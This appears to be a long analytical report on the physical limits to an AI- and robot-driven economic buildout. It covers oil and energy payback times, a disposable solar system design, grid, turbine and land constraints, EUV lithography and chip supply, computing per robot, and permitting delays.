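Unlike copper, most oil is used up, because people burn it for transport or to heat buildings. To find how much oil it takes to build an economy, Binder estimates how much went into the buildings and equipment that exist now. Investment has averaged about a quarter of world output, and the industries that produce investment goods use one and a half to two times as much energy per dollar as the average. He concludes that about a third of the 1,572 billion barrels extracted so far, or roughly 500 billion, went into today's buildings and equipment.

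About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. An economy four times the present size would need three more sets of buildings and equipment as large as today's. At 500 billion barrels each, building them would use up all the remaining oil.

That leaves no oil for trucks, plastics and heating during construction. With those uses included, Binder estimates that one doubling would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. At that rate, the remaining oil would support an economy only two and a half to three times as large as today's. Cheap oil would run out sooner. Middle Eastern onshore fields break even at about $27 a barrel, American shale at $55, oil sands at $65 and Arctic oil at $90. Binder expects that after one doubling, producing each barrel will take about twice as much equipment as it does now.

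Gas would last longer, because companies have extracted only 16 percent of the recoverable supply. Binder expects gas shortages once the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support many more doublings of the economy than gas could.

The oil shortage would therefore affect vehicles, ships and plastics more than power plants, most of which burn other fuels. Switching to electric trucks and mining machines could avoid much of the shortage. For uses that need a liquid fuel, companies could make one from electricity. In *China is killing the US on energy*, an August 2025 interview, Casey Handmer told Patel that his company, Terraform Industries, is developing such fuels. Making them would ease the oil shortage but require more power plants.

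### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, it could supply only a tenth of a new panel each day. The growth rate *g* therefore cannot exceed

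*g* = 1/*T*

where *T* is the payback time. With a payback time of ten days, the panels could not double in less than about a week, even if factories, robots and land were free. The rest of the economy could not keep growing faster than that either, because it would need more energy than the panels could supply.

Binder calculates a similar payback time for whole industries, based on how much of its own product an industry needs in order to expand, including what its suppliers use. The payback time is 18 days for steel and about a month for machine tools and today's power plants. If the economy ran on today's utility-scale solar panels instead of fossil fuels, the payback time for electricity would be 1.6 years. Growth could then not exceed 0.64 a year, and Binder gets 0.48 once the economy also has to build everything else. Fossil power plants have a much shorter payback time because their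 fuel already contains stored energy, and building a plant takes little electricity compared with what it generates.

These figures come from the version of his model without facilities for human workers, in which a fossil-fueled economy grows at 1.15 a year. If energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, and the doubling time would fall from about seven months to five and a half. The production of steel, machine tools and other equipment would then limit growth.

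### A solar power system designed to last one year

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel protects it from the weather for 25 years. That durability is wasted if power supply doubles every few months, so Binder designed a solar system to last one year, with help from Anthropic's Claude. His interview with Forethought covers why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure.

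His panel is a thin plastic film that robots would roll out and staple to the ground, much as farmers lay plastic mulch. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a class of light-absorbing crystal. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs infrared. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square meter and would average 40 watts per square meter over day and night at a sunny site. In a little over a day, it would generate as much energy as it took to make.

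Delivering the power takes more energy than making the panels. Copper cables carry current to a converter at the center of each one-hectare field. The converter raises the voltage so the line to the factories can use thinner wires. For each kilowatt sent 1,000 kilometers, the line needs about 3 kilograms of aluminum conductor and 13 kilograms of steel for the towers.

Binder uses iron-air batteries to store electricity for the night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and letting the iron rust releases the energy. The batteries return only about 55 percent of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries. But iron ore costs almost nothing, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material to store the same amount of energy.

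The table gives the payback time of the complete system in days.

| Distance to the factories | Without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because it lets a line carry a steady current. Without storage, the line has to carry the noon peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power. In the 1,000-kilometer system with storage, cables, converters and lines account for nearly two-thirds of the energy used to build it.

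Better chemistry could somewhat reduce the energy needed to make the materials. If each material took only the thermodynamic minimum to produce, the 1,000-kilometer system would need about three days to generate the energy used to make it. But the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely reduced that ratio. Most of Binder's gain over today's panels comes from using less material.

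### Adding the factories and the transport

A payback time of ten days does not include the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels, wires and batteries. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a factory spreads that energy over decades of output. In an economy growing at rate *g*, the average machine is only 1/*g* old, so there is much less output to spread the energy over.

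Binder estimates how long each kind of plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminum smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules to produce, so it breaks even in about 16 days. A factory for power chips needs 151 days. Adding up all 36 processes gives a payback time, in days, of

*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

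for the 1,000-kilometer system with storage, where *g* is now the growth rate per day. Setting *g* equal to 1/*T* gives a rate of about 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build the factories raises it to 16 days.

Transport and other waiting time slow growth further. Binder adds up to twelve days at each link in the supply chain and finds that the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month for systems with and without storage, at 0 and 1,000 kilometers.

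The estimates for factories are less reliable than those for panels. Claude sized the plants and estimated that most would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest furnaces up to five. If every plant in Binder's system took six months, like the fastest car plants today, his equation would give a doubling time of roughly five weeks. With factories as heavy as today's, he gets a doubling time of 32 days before construction delays. With both changes, the doubling time would be very roughly two months, still far shorter than today's solar panels could support.

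### Cells, materials and location

No company makes Binder's double perovskite cells on a large scale. The best such cells in laboratories convert 28 percent of sunlight into electricity, and he assumes 25 percent for a complete panel. His panels would also have to survive wind, hail and moisture for a year under a few thin layers of plastic. The catalyst in his batteries has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. His fallback for the catalyst would reduce the battery's efficiency from 55 percent to about 50 percent.

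Early failures would matter little if the system really doubled every 16 days. Even if panels lasted only three months, the fleet would be almost 50 times larger by the time they failed. A short life matters more when something else slows growth. If chips or mines limited the economy to one doubling a year and panels lasted one year, half of all new panels would only replace old ones. Builders would then want sturdier panels, which take more energy to make. Binder's payback times therefore apply only to an economy that can already grow very fast.

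Binder's storage covers nights but not long cloudy spells or short winter days. Handmer estimates that running a solar-powered data center in Texas 99.99 percent of the time would take about 2.5 times as many panels as sizing it for the yearly average. Applying that factor to Binder's panels, cables and converters would raise the payback time at 1,000 kilometers from ten days to about fourteen.

The effect of location is harder to assess. Binder's shortest doubling times assume that mines, smelters, panel factories and solar fields are close together, but few places have strong sunshine and nearby sources of iron ore, bauxite and raw materials for plastic. His transport tests suggest that shipping materials between regions would add only days or weeks to the doubling time, if the ships and trains exist.

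Material reserves would allow only a few doublings of world energy use, which is now about 18 terawatts in all forms. Binder writes that the design would exhaust reserves of cesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, at around 100 terawatts, but the figures in his table imply limits of about 60 terawatts for cesium and 70 for iodine. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks perovskites without cesium should be possible.

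Those totals count each panel once. If the panels lasted only a year and 18 terawatts of them had to be replaced annually, iodine and cesium reserves would run out in three or four years without recycling. Robots could collect the old film, but recovering layers thinner than a thousandth of a millimeter would take energy that Binder does not count.

Annual metal supply would become a problem even sooner. Enough panels, cables and batteries for 18 terawatts would take about 16 million tonnes of copper, or eight months of the world's mine output. For the system to keep doubling every few weeks, copper output would soon have to double every few weeks too, but opening a mine now takes many years. Aluminum cables would reduce the demand for copper, but aluminum smelters would then have to expand just as quickly. Binder's calculation shows that energy supply would not prevent doublings in weeks,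 but it does not show that miners and manufacturers could deliver the materials that fast.

### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

Demand for electricity is arriving much faster than power companies can build to meet it. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, developers plan hundreds of US data centers that would each draw more than 300 megawatts, many of them over a gigawatt, and often expect to finish them in two or three years. The report describes this as unprecedented in the history of utilities and forecasts that the new power plants will require 10 to 15 percent more American natural gas.

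Most of these developers have chosen gas, although turbine makers are sold out for years. The makers have returned to roughly their production rate of the early 2000s, and Handmer thinks competition from solar power is one reason they hesitate to expand further. A bank that lends for a new turbine factory would wait three to five years for the first benefits, and the factory would then need customers for about 20 years. By then, solar might have become too cheap to compete with. AGI could increase this risk, since turbine makers would know that robots might soon build solar farms cheaply.

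Buyers also wait a long time for large transformers, and getting a grid connection can take years even when the equipment is available. In 2025, the renewable energy and storage projects waiting to connect to American grids had more combined capacity than all the country's existing power plants. Many of these projects will probably never be built, because developers often apply before they have secured land or money. Serious projects still have to wait behind them while the grid operator studies how each would affect the network and decides which lines need upgrading.

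Robots could do much of the physical work on power lines, but cheap robot labor would not shorten the years spent in court over land for new routes. Handmer attributes the high cost of power delivery to these legal delays and to wildfires, as well as to labor.

Solar panels are much easier to make than turbines. Handmer puts their price at about 8 cents a watt before tariffs, while a finished solar farm costs around a dollar a watt. Most of a farm's cost is therefore in frames, wiring, land and installation, where robots could help a lot. Production is concentrated in China, which Patel says makes about 20 times as many panels a year as the United States. Handmer thinks the United States is about five years behind and could build a complete domestic supply chain in two years or less, but only with something like a wartime effort. He has a commercial interest in solar power, and his timetable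 assumes no shortage of money or political will.

He also says that American factories are on track to make 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year. The United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average, so doubling that would take about 2 terawatts of panels at the 25 percent utilization he expects in Texas. If output started at 100 gigawatts a year and doubled every two years, the pace he gives for world production, making the 2 terawatts would take six years. If output doubled every year, it would take about four, which is close to Binder's estimate for the first doubling of electricity after full automation. Building enough extra panels for reliable winter power would add more than a year.

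### Building off the grid

A company can avoid the connection queue by building its own power plant. Handmer points out that aluminum producers used to do this. Elon Musk's company xAI put gas turbines on trailers beside its Colossus data center in Memphis, which let it start without waiting for new power lines. This worked because the site was near a gas pipeline and xAI found turbines to rent. Another company trying this would have to compete for the remaining turbines.

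Handmer's alternative is a data center surrounded by its own solar farm. For every megawatt, he estimates 10 acres of panels and six truckloads of batteries, enough to run for a day without sun. A 5-gigawatt site would need about 50,000 acres, or 200 square kilometers. He estimates that the land would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with roughly $250 billion for the chips. Patel suggests that the same site might need 30,000 people to install the panels, which is one reason companies prefer gas now. Robots would remove the need for so many installers.

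Backup generators would make such a site much smaller, because most of the extra panels are needed only for a few weeks of weak sunlight a year. Patel cites an estimate that the site would need 60 percent fewer panels if generators supplied about 10 percent of its power in winter.

In 2025, Handmer predicted that most new data centers breaking ground in 2027 would run mainly on solar power. Developers were still choosing gas for sites due to open in 2028 or later, so his forecast could come true only if they switched to solar very quickly. He argued that they would run out of gas turbines.

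Off-grid solar avoids the grid connection, the long-distance line and most of the large transformers. It still needs panels, batteries, copper, land and permission to build. A country cut off from Chinese panels and battery materials would gain little by building solar off-grid.

Off-grid power also suits some industries better than others. A data center needs only power, cooling and an optical fiber cable, so it can sit in an empty part of Texas. A steelworks needs thousands of tonnes of ore and a way to ship out the metal. Companies could still build off-grid steelworks near mines or railways, but they would have fewer sites to choose from.

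Leaving the grid also takes more equipment. On a shared grid, one region can send power to another when it is cloudy there, and customers with different working hours can use the same plants. An isolated factory needs enough panels and batteries to get through its worst week alone. The extra equipment is worth it for a company that would otherwise wait five years for grid power. But if every company left the grid, the economy would need far more panels and batteries than it would with a shared grid, at a time when equipment was its scarcest resource.

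Data centers would probably get power first in a shortage because they can afford to pay more for it. Handmer estimates that even a hundredfold increase in power costs would raise the price of a $100 AI subscription only to about $110. Smelters can afford much less of an increase, since each extra $100 per megawatt-hour adds about $1,500 to the cost of a tonne of aluminum. A shortage could therefore make the metal for robots scarce while the AI kept running.

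### Land for solar power

Electricity makes up about a fifth of the energy people use, or roughly 3.6 terawatts on average. Doubling the electricity supply with Binder's panels, at 40 watts per square meter, would take 90,000 square kilometers, about the area of Portugal. Losses from storage and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line would raise this to about 135,000 square kilometers. Handmer's figure of 10 acres per megawatt gives a similar area, 146,000 square kilometers, or about 0.1% of the world's land.

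These estimates assume that panels lie almost edge to edge. Most solar farms today leave gaps between rows so that panels don't shade each other and crews can reach them. If panels covered only half the ground, doubling world electricity generation would take an area about the size of Nevada.

Land becomes a serious limit only after many doublings of electricity generation. Five doublings would take about 4 million square kilometers of solar panels, or just under 3 percent of all land, and eight would take nearly a quarter. If generation doubled every year, the increase from 3 percent to nearly a quarter would take only three years.

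Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts. That is about 1,700 times today's electricity, enough for ten to eleven doublings. But this would require covering every farm, forest and city, and the estimate assumes that Antarctica and Norway get as much sun as a good solar site. A tenth of that area, with the same sunshine, would allow about seven doublings. Floating panels could add to this, though rough seas would make them more expensive.

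The early doublings need little land, so the distance between solar panels and factories matters more than the area available. By Binder's figures, the same solar installation takes more than twice as long to generate the energy used to build it when the factories are 1,000 kilometers away as when they are next to the panels. Builders would therefore compete for sunny land near ports, mines and existing factories, which is more likely to have an owner already.

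## Semiconductor fabrication

The AI that controls robots runs on advanced chips, and every factory that makes the most advanced ones depends on machines from a single company. Chips play a minor role in Binder's growth calculation, because robots and data centers together make up only about 2 percent of output in a fast-growing economy. Coleman, an engineer at one of Samsung's American fabs (chip factories), thinks chip production would be much harder to expand. In *John Coleman's Shortform*, he forecasts that AGI would speed it up only slightly over two or three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time. Both could be right if chip output grows slowly but is still enough for all the robots that other shortages allow. Whether it is enough depends on how much computing a robot needs, and the best-known estimate of that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either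 direction.

### From wafer to finished chip

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. Machines build the circuits one layer at a time. For each layer, they deposit a film of material and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. Then, in a step called lithography, they project light onto the wafer in the pattern of a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines etch the pattern into the film and clean the wafer for the next layer. Lithography accounts for about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic chip, the kind that does calculations, according to Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

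Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 7, 5 or 3 nanometers, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. A wafer made with a 3-nanometer process goes through lithography about 70 times. Around 20 of those passes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer patterns than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used for the rest. Fabrication involves thousands of steps in all, and a wafer can take months to complete them.

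The fab then tests the chips, and the share that work is called the yield. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and mounts the good chips. For AI chips, the plant places processors beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so data can move quickly between them. The leading packaging method is CoWoS, from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker.

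Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost $300 million to $400 million each. Inside one, a laser hits a falling droplet of tin three times, and the last hit makes it give off EUV light. About 18 precisely shaped mirrors, mostly from the German optics company Carl Zeiss, steer the light. The mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at up to 9 g, and each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it.

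ASML also depends on specialists. Its light source comes from San Diego, and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the optics, and estimates that the whole supply chain has over ten thousand suppliers. A large fab contains about 2,000 machines, according to Semiconductor Digest. Without enough EUV machines, many of the others would stand idle.

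### How fast the supply of EUV machines can grow

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would raise capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October it was clear that this would not meet demand, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to make more in 2028.

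These plans already exceed one expert forecast. In March, Dylan Patel expected ASML to make 80 machines in 2027 and only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML may now pass 100 two years earlier. Patel had blamed the slow expansion partly on suppliers who remembered past slumps and did not believe the demand would last. After customers made longer-term commitments in the first half of 2026, ASML found room to expand in its existing buildings. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), neither of the 30 percent increases needs a new clean room. Larger increases might need one, and CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase of ASML's new site in Eindhoven will not be finished until 2029.

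If annual output of EUV machines grows 30 percent a year, it doubles in 2.6 years. Chip production depends more on how many machines fabs already have, which Dylan Patel puts at 250 to 300. ASML would make 260 more from 2026 to 2028, roughly doubling that number. Chipmakers can also get more from each machine. ASML's next model will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and the company sells upgrades for older machines, which fabs can install much sooner than a new machine.

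Patel estimates how much computing capacity EUV machines can produce, which the industry measures by the electricity the chips use. Making one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV passes. He assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so 3.5 machines could make a gigawatt of chips in a year. The machines now installed could therefore make 70 to 85 gigawatts a year if they made only these chips. The assumed speed may be too cautious. At the full 230 wafers an hour, little more than one machine would be enough, though older machines are slower and demanding layers need longer exposures.

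### Building and starting a fab

Fabs take about two years to build in Taiwan and China, but have recently taken longer in the United States. TrendForce reports figures from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, on 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives separate figures for the 2010s. The last column shows figures from the construction company Exyte, reported by Semiconductor Digest, which also include time for design and permits.

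| Country | Groundbreaking to production, 1990–2020 | Groundbreaking to production, 2010s | Design and permits to first wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days | about 20 months |
| China | 701 days | 675 days | not given |
| United States | 736 days | 918 days | 38 months |

The Taiwanese figure in the last column describes one very large fab, so the usual gap may be smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and to crews that do not work around the clock. Inexperience also adds to the delay. TSMC took about five years to get its first Arizona fab from groundbreaking to production but expects later ones there to take about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

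A fab needs months of work after its building is finished. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab by October 2026, but Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the start of high-volume production. Installing and adjusting the machines will therefore take at least nine months. Newcomers probably need longer. For his planned Terafab project, Elon Musk is aiming for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production more than a year later, but he calls even that schedule very uncertain.

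However, chipmakers can build many fabs at once. TSMC is working on about 20 fabs and packaging plants, up from the four or five it used to build at a time, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* (2026). It expects capacity for its newest chips, the 2-nanometer generation, to more than double in 2027. Capacity for advanced chips as a whole is growing more slowly than that, because production of a new generation always starts from a small base.

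### Memory and packaging

AI chips take more memory wafers than logic wafers. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory used to make HBM. Memory is already scarce, and in March he expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again.

*Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, an upcurious newsletter that draws on Patel's figures, argues that memory is scarce partly because memory makers have no building space for more machines. It estimates that HBM takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. New memory fabs compete with logic fabs for EUV machines, and memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026.

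Packaging is easier to expand than chipmaking because it is much simpler. But TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity falls short of demand despite large yearly increases, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). A robot boom would start with AI companies already buying everything these suppliers can make.

### A fab engineer's forecast

Coleman, who builds AI systems for chip production, asks how much faster chip output would grow if AI could suddenly do all white-collar digital work at ten times human speed. His baseline is annual growth of 7 percent for all chips and 14 percent for advanced ones (7 nanometers and below). Over the next two to three years, he expects such AI to raise those rates to 8.4 to 9.1 percent and 16.8 to 18.2 percent, even if capable humanoid robots were also available. After three years, the world would be making only about 8 to 11 percent more advanced chips than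 it otherwise would.

Coleman is 70 to 80 percent confident in his account of the bottlenecks, but much less sure about what AGI could do. For his forecast, he multiplies the growth rates by 1.2 to 1.3, which he calls "ultimately a guess" based on his experience and reading.

Coleman's leading bottleneck is ASML. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation at the fab, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. AI could speed up design and planning, but ASML's suppliers would still have to grind the optics, and ASML would still have to test the machines. Coleman at one point gives ASML's output as 65 machines a quarter, but it is 65 a year, so the bottleneck is tighter than that passage suggests. However, ASML's expansion plans make his forecast look low, because even without AGI they would increase the number of EUV machines in use by about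 25% a year, which is faster than his highest forecast for advanced chips. Chip output may grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer designs need more EUV passes per wafer.

The next bottleneck is yield. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab is making a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to run real wafers, find out what went wrong, adjust the process and try again. Coleman writes that this has taken one to two years for each new generation. AI could analyze the results almost at once, but each run can still take months, and he doubts that simulations could replace real wafers. This argument is good for new kinds of chip but weaker for a fab that copies a process that already works, as TSMC is doing with its new 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan. An economy trying to grow quickly could build many copies of today's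 best fabs and delay the next generation.

He also lists processes that nobody can hurry, such as hardening concrete, clearing dust from a clean room, and running new equipment for weeks or months until hidden faults appear. These would add months to a project but would not stop companies from starting more projects at the same time.

Construction takes 18 to 38 months by his figures, and he expects AI to save three to six months through better scheduling. His estimate of the savings does not account for robots doing the construction. Human crews in Taiwan already finish in about half the time it takes in the United States, so American projects could save more than six months if the rules allow it.

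Coleman expects little from humanoid robots, for reasons that concern work inside existing fabs. Machines already do nearly everything there except maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal in a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1 percent. Technicians are scarce, and 39 percent of American fab technician jobs may be vacant by 2030, but entry-level training takes only eight to ten weeks.

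That seems right for existing fabs, but robots would matter more at the companies that build fabs, polish mirrors and assemble lithography machines. Coleman hardly considers how much robots could expand those companies. His forecast also covers only two or three years, and a fab begun on the day AGI arrived would barely have opened by then. Even a very successful expansion would show up mostly after the forecast ends, so the forecast is more useful for the start of a buildout than for its later doublings.

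### Computing for 100 million robots

Binder assumes that the AI controlling each robot runs in a data center. His standard server holds eight of Nvidia's H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Together they perform about 30 petaflops, or 30 quadrillion calculations a second. At one petaflop per robot, his figure for the computing power of a human brain, a server could run 30 robots at a time. A person who works 2,000 hours a year is on the job less than a quarter of the time, so a server running its robots around the clock can replace about 130 human workers.

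A hundred million robots working all day would need about 3.3 million servers with 27 million GPUs. At 12 kilowatts per server, the data centers would draw 40 gigawatts, and the robots' own motors and electronics would draw another 100 gigawatts. At $425,000 per server, the computing would cost $1.4 trillion, or about $14,000 per robot, roughly half the $30,000 assumed for the robot's body.

Two rough estimates suggest how much AI computing the industry produces now. In March, Dylan Patel said American companies were investing nearly a trillion dollars in data centers in 2026, and that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion. That would pay for at most 20 gigawatts a year, since some of the money goes to land, power and later projects. His interviewer suggested a round figure of 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometers, enough for about 33 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if AI took them all. So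 the 40 gigawatts for 100 million robots would be one or two years of present output. The robots would probably need fewer gigawatts than that, because Rubin chips do more work per watt than Binder's H100s.

All these figures depend on the one-petaflop estimate, which is by far the most uncertain input to the calculation. It comes from Carlsmith's study of the human brain, which gives a plausible range from a hundredth of that to a hundred times as much.

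| Petaflops per robot | GPUs for 100 million robots | Data center power | Computing cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 270,000 | 0.4 GW | $140 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 million | 4 GW | $1,400 |
| 1 | 27 million | 40 GW | $14,000 |
| 10 | 270 million | 400 GW | $140,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 billion | 4,000 GW | $1.4 million |

In the top row, a robot's computing would cost less than one of its joints. In the bottom row, the data centers would use more electricity than the world does now, and hardly anyone would buy the robots.

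If existing EUV machines made only chips for robots, they could supply roughly 180 to 210 million new robots a year at one petaflop each. Today's supply of planetary gearboxes is enough for half a million, and Epoch AI's most optimistic expansion would raise that to about 15 million by 2030. Robot makers would therefore run out of gearboxes long before chips, even if they got only a tenth of the advanced chips. If each robot needed ten petaflops, all of today's EUV machines would support about 20 million robots a year, and a tenth of the chips would be enough for only 2 million. At 100 petaflops per robot, chips would be one of the tightest limits from the start.

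Robot makers would have to compete with other buyers for chips. Replacing 100 million office workers would take only about 770,000 servers, assuming one petaflop per brain. But AI companies also want chips for research and for training better models, and they might outbid robot makers. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 gigawatts each by the end of 2027. That is half the computing in the 100-million-robot example.

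### What a cost model can miss

In Binder's model, the economy still doubles in a year and a half when robots and computing cost ten times as much. This shows that growth could continue even if chips were very expensive, but not that it could continue if nobody could make them fast enough.

EUV machines can limit the supply of computing even though they account for little of its cost. The 3.5 machines needed for each gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the finished data center, and they go on making chips for years. Doubling their price would therefore make computing only slightly more expensive. But if ASML can make only 110 machines in a year, a higher price affects who gets them without increasing the number made that year.

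*The AI Industrial Explosion* cannot reveal this kind of shortage, because it assumes that every industry can grow as fast as the economy requires. Suppose the economy doubled every year while the number of EUV machines doubled every three years. After three years, the economy would be eight times as large with only twice as many EUV machines, so each machine would have to support four times as much economic output as it does now.

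The model's assumption may still be reasonable in the long run. No law of physics prevents Zeiss from building more mirror factories. Dylan Patel mostly blames cautious suppliers and a lack of specialists. AGI could help with both, since it would give suppliers a reason to expand and could do specialists' work in as many places as needed. It would first have to learn what the specialists know, much of which may never have been written down. The new factories would also need precise machines, and their mirrors would have to pass the same tests. Neither Binder nor Coleman estimates how long doubling mirror output would take, though that may matter more than any cost in Binder's tables.

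The supply chain also crosses many borders. Export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many, since ASML took another five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. Any country cut off from ASML would have to go through the same process, though AGI could shorten it. China has also limited exports, and TSMC has begun exploring equipment with fewer rare earth parts in case it does so again, according to Observer.

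### Ways round a chip shortage

Robot makers could use older chips. Fabs can make 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines alone, and ASML can build about 130 of its more advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV output. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that the loss of speed would be modest, since one of Nvidia's recent chips is only about three times as fast as a 7-nanometer chip from 2020 on the same type of calculation.

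Dylan Patel replied that this comparison leaves out the time lost moving data. A large AI model runs on many chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and perhaps a tenth of that between racks. When each chip has less computing power, more of the data has to move between chips and racks. Patel cites a gap of about 20-fold between two generations of Nvidia chips running the same large models, much more than the difference in their calculation speeds would suggest. But he adds that fabs make both generations with the same process. Most of the gap must therefore come from design and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to older chips. Smaller models also lose less time moving data. If a robot's controller fits on one or two chips, little data has to travel between them.

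Smaller controllers would help more than older chips would. A warehouse robot doesn't need to do everything a human brain does, and Binder notes that specialized AI already beats people on many tasks while using less computing. A large model could plan the day's work for a whole site, while a small one in each robot handled balance and grip. If the average robot then needed a tenth of a petaflop instead of one, the same fabs could support ten times as many robots. More efficient software would also reduce the computing needed by robots already in use, without requiring new factories. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, though Binder's calculation holds it fixed.

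Taking chips from other uses offers a quick but limited gain. Dylan Patel argues that the easy transfers have already happened, because AI has taken much of the capacity that phones and PCs once used, and Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker. More memory capacity may be available to divert than he suggests. If AI takes only about a fifth of DRAM wafers, as upcurious estimates, governments or high prices could still divert some of the rest. TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips.

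The largest reserve of chips is in AI data centers. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach 20 gigawatts, their chips could control 50 million robots at one petaflop each, more than Binder expects to be in use in the fourth year after full automation. The chips could switch within a day from answering questions to controlling robots. Their owners would lose the research or office work the chips had been doing, and might prefer to keep the chips on that work.

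Measuring how much computing each robot needs would settle more of this dispute than another forecast of chip output. A company could run robots through full shifts of assembly, repair and construction work, and publish how much computing each job used and how often the robot failed. If a tenth of a petaflop per robot were enough, today's fabs could supply robot makers for years. If robots needed ten petaflops or more, growth would depend on how fast ASML and its suppliers could expand. Coleman would change his mind if AGI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's output would then be doubling about every 15 months, still slightly too slow to keep up with an economy that doubled every year.

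## Permits, land rights and political consent

A company may have the machines, ore and power for a new plant but be unable to open it because an authority hasn't approved the site. The construction delays in *The AI Industrial Explosion* include no time for permits, although Binder expects regulation to slow a real buildout. How much this omission matters depends on whether authorities delay permits, limit how many projects they approve each year, or refuse permits altogether.

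### Delay, approval capacity and refusal

A permitting delay of known length does little harm, because builders can apply early and commit little steel before approval. The faster the economy grows, the more plants they would have to apply for in advance. With a ten-year wait, they would have to apply for about a thousand times as many plants as they were opening if the economy doubled every year, and five or six times as many if it doubled every four years.

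Applying early also has to be cheap. Draft Texas rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid would make a developer who withdrew pay the utility's costs and get back only a fifth of the remaining deposit, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Rules like these discourage speculative applications, but they also penalize a builder who applies early for plants it expects to need and later has to withdraw.

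Permit delays do more harm when builders can't predict how long they will last. If a permit might arrive next year or in five years, the builder can either order machines now and risk leaving them idle, or order them after the permit arrives and then wait for delivery.

The number of applications an authority can handle may also be limited. Suppose it can approve 100 plants this year and raises that number by 20 percent a year, while applications start at 100 and double every year. Five years later, 3,200 applications arrive and the authority can approve about 250. According to an essay from the Civitas Institute, the Obama administration's attempt to bring greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act's permit system would have increased the number of regulated facilities more than a hundredfold and overwhelmed the Environmental Protection Agency. An industry that doubled its number of plants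 every year would reach a hundredfold increase in under seven years. Building larger plants would reduce the number of permits needed, and an authority could approve a hundred identical plants in one decision.

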